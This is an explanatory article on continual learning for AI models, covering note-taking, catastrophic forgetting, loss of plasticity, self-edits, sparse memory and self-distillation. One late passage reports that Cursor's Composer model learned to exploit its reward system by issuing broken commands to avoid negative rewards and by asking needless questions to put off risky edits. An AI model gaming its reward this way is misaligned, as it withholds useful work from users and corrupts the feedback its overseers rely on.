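Keeping notes may not be enough, because agents often fail to use the knowledge they have kept. Qin and colleagues tested this by giving agents summaries of relevant or unrelated earlier experiments. The relevant summaries improved the first solution for three of four models, but they made little difference to the final results and made GPT-5.6 Sol's worse. Very specific summaries also led Sonnet 4.6 to stay with a weaker kind of forecasting model. Longer contexts would not solve this, and they would give the agent more old experience to sort through.

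Notes may also fail to make up for a missing skill, as with the model trained on elementary-school text, which could not do harder maths. An agent may therefore need its weights changed to do a job that requires a new skill.

Notes are probably enough when the job mainly requires facts that an agent can write down and check, such as the meaning of a database column. There is much less evidence that notes are enough when the agent has to combine weak clues from many assignments, as in the survival estimates, where memory helped some agents and hurt others. But none of these tests compared note-taking with weight updates, so they don't show that changing the weights would work better. They are also short, with at most a few hundred assignments, whereas an employee may do thousands in a year.

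## Changing the weights after training

Further training can give a model skills that notes and prompts cannot, but it often damages skills the model already has. After very long training, a network can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers have greatly reduced both problems in experiments, mostly with small or medium-sized models. Nobody has shown that a large model can keep learning from its work for years without regular checks and repairs.

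### How new training erases old skills

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an earlier one. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. The loss on A is lowest at w = 1, and the loss on B is lowest at w = −1. If a developer trains the model on A and then on B, the weight moves from 1 to −1 and the loss on A rises from 0 to 4, because the second round of training contains no examples of A to keep that loss low.

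One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from A's solution. With a penalty of strength k, training on B minimises

(w + 1)² + k(w − 1)²

which gives

w = (k − 1) / (k + 1)

No value of k solves both tasks. With k = 1, the weight ends at 0 and the loss is 1 on both tasks. With k = 9, the weight ends at 0.8, where the loss is 0.04 on A but 3.24 on B.

A second weight can remove the conflict. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1, and in task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is −1. The weights −1 and 2 solve both tasks. But if both weights start at zero, training on A sets them both to 0.5. Training on B then changes only w₁, because the second input is 0, and leaves the weights at −1 and 0.5. The output for A is now −0.5, so the model has forgotten A even though it could have solved both tasks.

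Training on both tasks together would have found −1 and 2. This is the idea behind replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. It works well, but the old data keeps growing. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models now go through several rounds of training with different purposes, so developers have to decide how much data from each round to replay. Someone who adapts another company's model often can't replay the original training data, because most companies don't publish it.

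In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty called elastic weight consolidation. The method estimates how much the old task depends on each weight and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily, leaving the others freer to change. It helps most when the tasks rely on different weights. In the two-weight example, A depends equally on both, so penalising each weight separately would again produce a compromise.

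### Networks that stop learning

Replay and penalties protect what a network has already learned, but they don't guarantee that it can keep learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using long sequences of simple tasks. In each task, a convolutional network learned to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses. There are about half a million possible pairs. They trained the network on each pair with 250 passes through 1,200 pictures, tested it on 200 others, and then moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning.

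The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear classifier or worse, depending on the training step size. A linear classifier has no intermediate layers, so the deep network had lost nearly all the benefit of its depth. The team tried many designs and settings, but these mainly changed when the decline began.

In another experiment, a network was trained on five classes from CIFAR-100, and five more were added at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes.

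A simulated four-legged robot lost even more while learning to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. This kind of failure can therefore happen even when the task stays the same, although the robot's training data still changes with its behaviour.

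### Inactive units and continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues examined the networks for causes of the loss of plasticity. Each unit in a network combines several inputs into one output. As training went on, more and more units became dormant, or almost never active. The remaining units became more alike, so later layers received less varied inputs. The weights also tended to grow. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

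At the start of training, random weights give the units variety. Ordinary training supplies no more of it later. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Track how much each unit contributes to the next layer. The measure is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Occasionally pick the unit that contributes least, ignoring recently replaced ones.
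4. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's output at first.

The replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced a fraction of 10⁻⁵ of the eligible units per update. For a layer of 512 units, this comes to

512 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.005 units per update

or about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit was safe from replacement for its first 1,000 updates, since it would otherwise have been the least useful one.

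Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs over 5,000 tasks. A penalty on large weights also let the network keep improving on the ImageNet pairs. The robot used both methods, because continual backpropagation alone was very sensitive to its settings, and it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

Later methods choose what to reset in other ways. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit when its activity appears to have dropped to zero. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2026), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, reset individual weights and found that this preserved plasticity in a wider range of settings than resetting units.

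### Whether larger language models are safe from this

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) of the AI company Zyphra trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

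At first the models got better at learning Vietnamese, since knowing other languages helped. Then they got worse. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The team fitted a formula for when it starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the start of the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline will start after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Developers already train models of that size on more text.

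The formula extrapolates far beyond its data, and the measured effects were fairly small. A model past the predicted point may learn slightly more slowly, a much milder effect than the walking robot's collapse. But the three smallest models showed the same pattern when the team mixed all eight languages, so ordinary training may cause it too.

The causes of plasticity loss are also less clear than in the earlier work. More than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant in the model with 53 million weights. But the model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and its learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though its share of dormant units had stopped rising. Weight growth was not consistently related to the decline either. Resetting dormant units may therefore help language models less than it helped the image networks, but the Zyphra team did not test this.

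### Training on the model's own study notes

To teach a language model the content of a document, a developer might simply fine-tune it on the text. This does surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead had a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage.
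2. For each version, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on it.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best answers.

The table shows the percentage of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after learning either one passage at a time or 200 passages together.

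| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before step 4 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of this practice, the small model wrote more useful notes for itself than GPT-4.1 did, although the difference for single passages was tiny. The team also used SEAL to choose settings for test-time training on ARC puzzles, and the success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. This test covered only eight puzzles, which the team had picked because a model of that size could solve them with the right settings.

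SEAL has no protection against forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined. Step 4 also takes a lot of computation because testing each self-edit requires fine-tuning and running a whole model, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues limited the damage by changing very few weights for each new fact. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model consults only a small number of slots for each token. Some of these serve general purposes such as grammar, so updating every slot that the new text uses would still cause forgetting. The team therefore scored each slot by

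(its share of lookups for the new text) × log(1,001 / (1 + n))

where n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however often the new text needs it. Training then changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, then fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, by 71% with LoRA (a common method that trains a small set of added weights), and by 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two.

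Lin and colleagues built the memory into the model before its original training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to models that are already trained, and also reports little forgetting. Both projects mainly taught facts, which suit a memory made of separate slots. A skill such as long division probably involves far more of the network, and these experiments don't show whether 500 slots could hold it.

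*Towards Continual Learning* (October 2026) restricts the updates in another way, by blocking changes along up to 99% of the directions in each layer and allowing changes only along those with the least influence on the layer's existing behaviour. Fine-tuning on written examples tends to change layers along the most influential directions, whereas reinforcement learning mostly avoids them. The method nearly eliminated forgetting in the largest models tested, and its benefit grew with model size and the amount of data.

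### A model as its own teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, move knowledge from a model's context into its weights. They run the same model in two roles. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer of its own, and training makes its probability for each token more like the teacher's. In the basic version, the loss for an answer y to a question x, with an expert example c, is the average over the student's answers of

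log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x, c)]

where P is the student's probability and Q is the teacher's. The loss is lowest when the two agree. (In practice, a related measure worked better.)

This resembles DAgger, the method that stopped a racing program from falling off the track, because the student gets corrections in situations it reached itself. It also requires smaller changes than copying the expert would. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded in 42% of cases alone and in 100% with an expert example in its prompt. With the example, its answers were still much closer to its normal way of writing than those of a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers.

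The team trained one model on science questions, then tool use, then medical questions. The model kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. In a separate experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The indirect questions didn't mention the new facts but could only be answered by using them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

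| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles alone | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training; the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Putting the right article in the prompt still worked slightly better than any change to the weights. But that comparison assumes that the search always finds the right article, and the model has to process the article again every time.

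Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, and it did not eliminate forgetting. The method also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt, because the prompted model acts as the teacher. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but was four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion.

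In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan let a model edit its own weights directly, without any training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) also includes a test in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself. According to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights studied its failed maths answers and found an internal signal that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space. The model weakened that signal and scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. It probably became better at finishing its answers, which is useful, but this is not evidence that it can write new knowledge into its weights.

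### Regular updates of models in use

Developers can also update a model every few months with recent web text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Five of the six got better at questions about news from after their original training, and five got better at questions about older news. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

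The team attributes the lack of overall forgetting mainly to accidental replay. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each new collection were new. The rest had appeared in earlier collections, and many of those pages still covered older events. An update with only new material, such as a company's private records, would not have this protection against forgetting.

Many individual answers also change in ways that the averages don't show. For the model that improved most, 25.3% of answers to true-or-false questions about recent news changed from wrong to right, and 13.1% changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be luck, since guessing is right half the time, but a user could still find that an answer they relied on was wrong after an update.

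Models that had already trained on more text for their size generally gained less. This fits the Zyphra results, although the models also differed in other ways. A carefully selected set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion, and most of the gain came in the first third of training, so short, frequent updates may be enough.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version about every five hours. It collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if no new faults appear. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the signals include whether a user kept the model's edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied message afterwards.

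The reported gains are modest. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, users kept 2.28% more of the edits made by Composer 1.5 and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also learned to exploit the reward system, sometimes issuing broken commands to avoid a negative reward and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Cursor's staff had to find and correct these habits, so the system does not learn on its own as an employee does.

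### Reasons to keep the weights fixed

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is the loss of certification, which for many companies is a bigger obstacle than the computation. A model that has been in use for a while has test results, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, and perhaps an outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. After an update, somebody has to repeat at least part of this work, and a model that changed with every conversation would never have a settled version to test.

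Fixed weights also make a model easier to share. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a thousand customers would take up 54 terabytes. A server could also no longer use a single copy to process their requests together. Adding a small set of weights for each customer would greatly reduce these problems, but each set would still need its own tests.

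If all customers share the updated weights, one customer's mistakes and private information can affect the others. An error that training has spread over millions of weights is much harder to remove than a wrong note in a database, which is easy to find and delete. Restoring an older version of the model removes the error, but also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

### Whether continual weight updates are necessary

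Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the plasticity study, thinks a mind that stops learning is missing something essential. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

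The published experiments show that continual backpropagation preserves a network's ability to learn, but they don't yet show that it prevents forgetting. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network kept its old knowledge because it was still being trained on all the old pictures. Replacing only the least useful units should limit the damage to old skills, but ordinary training continues to change all the other weights, and those changes cause forgetting.

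The complexity of the world is also an argument for adapting in general, including by taking notes. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed must also show that notes and context cannot hold what an agent has to learn. That is more plausible for new skills, such as the maths that LittleLearner could not learn from its prompt, than for facts.

Others expect long contexts, good notes and occasional retraining to be enough. The updates with recent web text support this view for general knowledge. If a new skill is useful to many people, a developer can add it to the next version. With a new version every five hours, periodic learning differs little from continual learning.

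The case for continually updating a model's weights is strongest when a skill matters only to one workplace and takes long practice to learn. No developer would build such a skill into a general model, and it may be too complex to write down. A good test would give two copies of an agent the same job for several months, let one update its weights and the other update only its notes, then compare their work and what each forgot.
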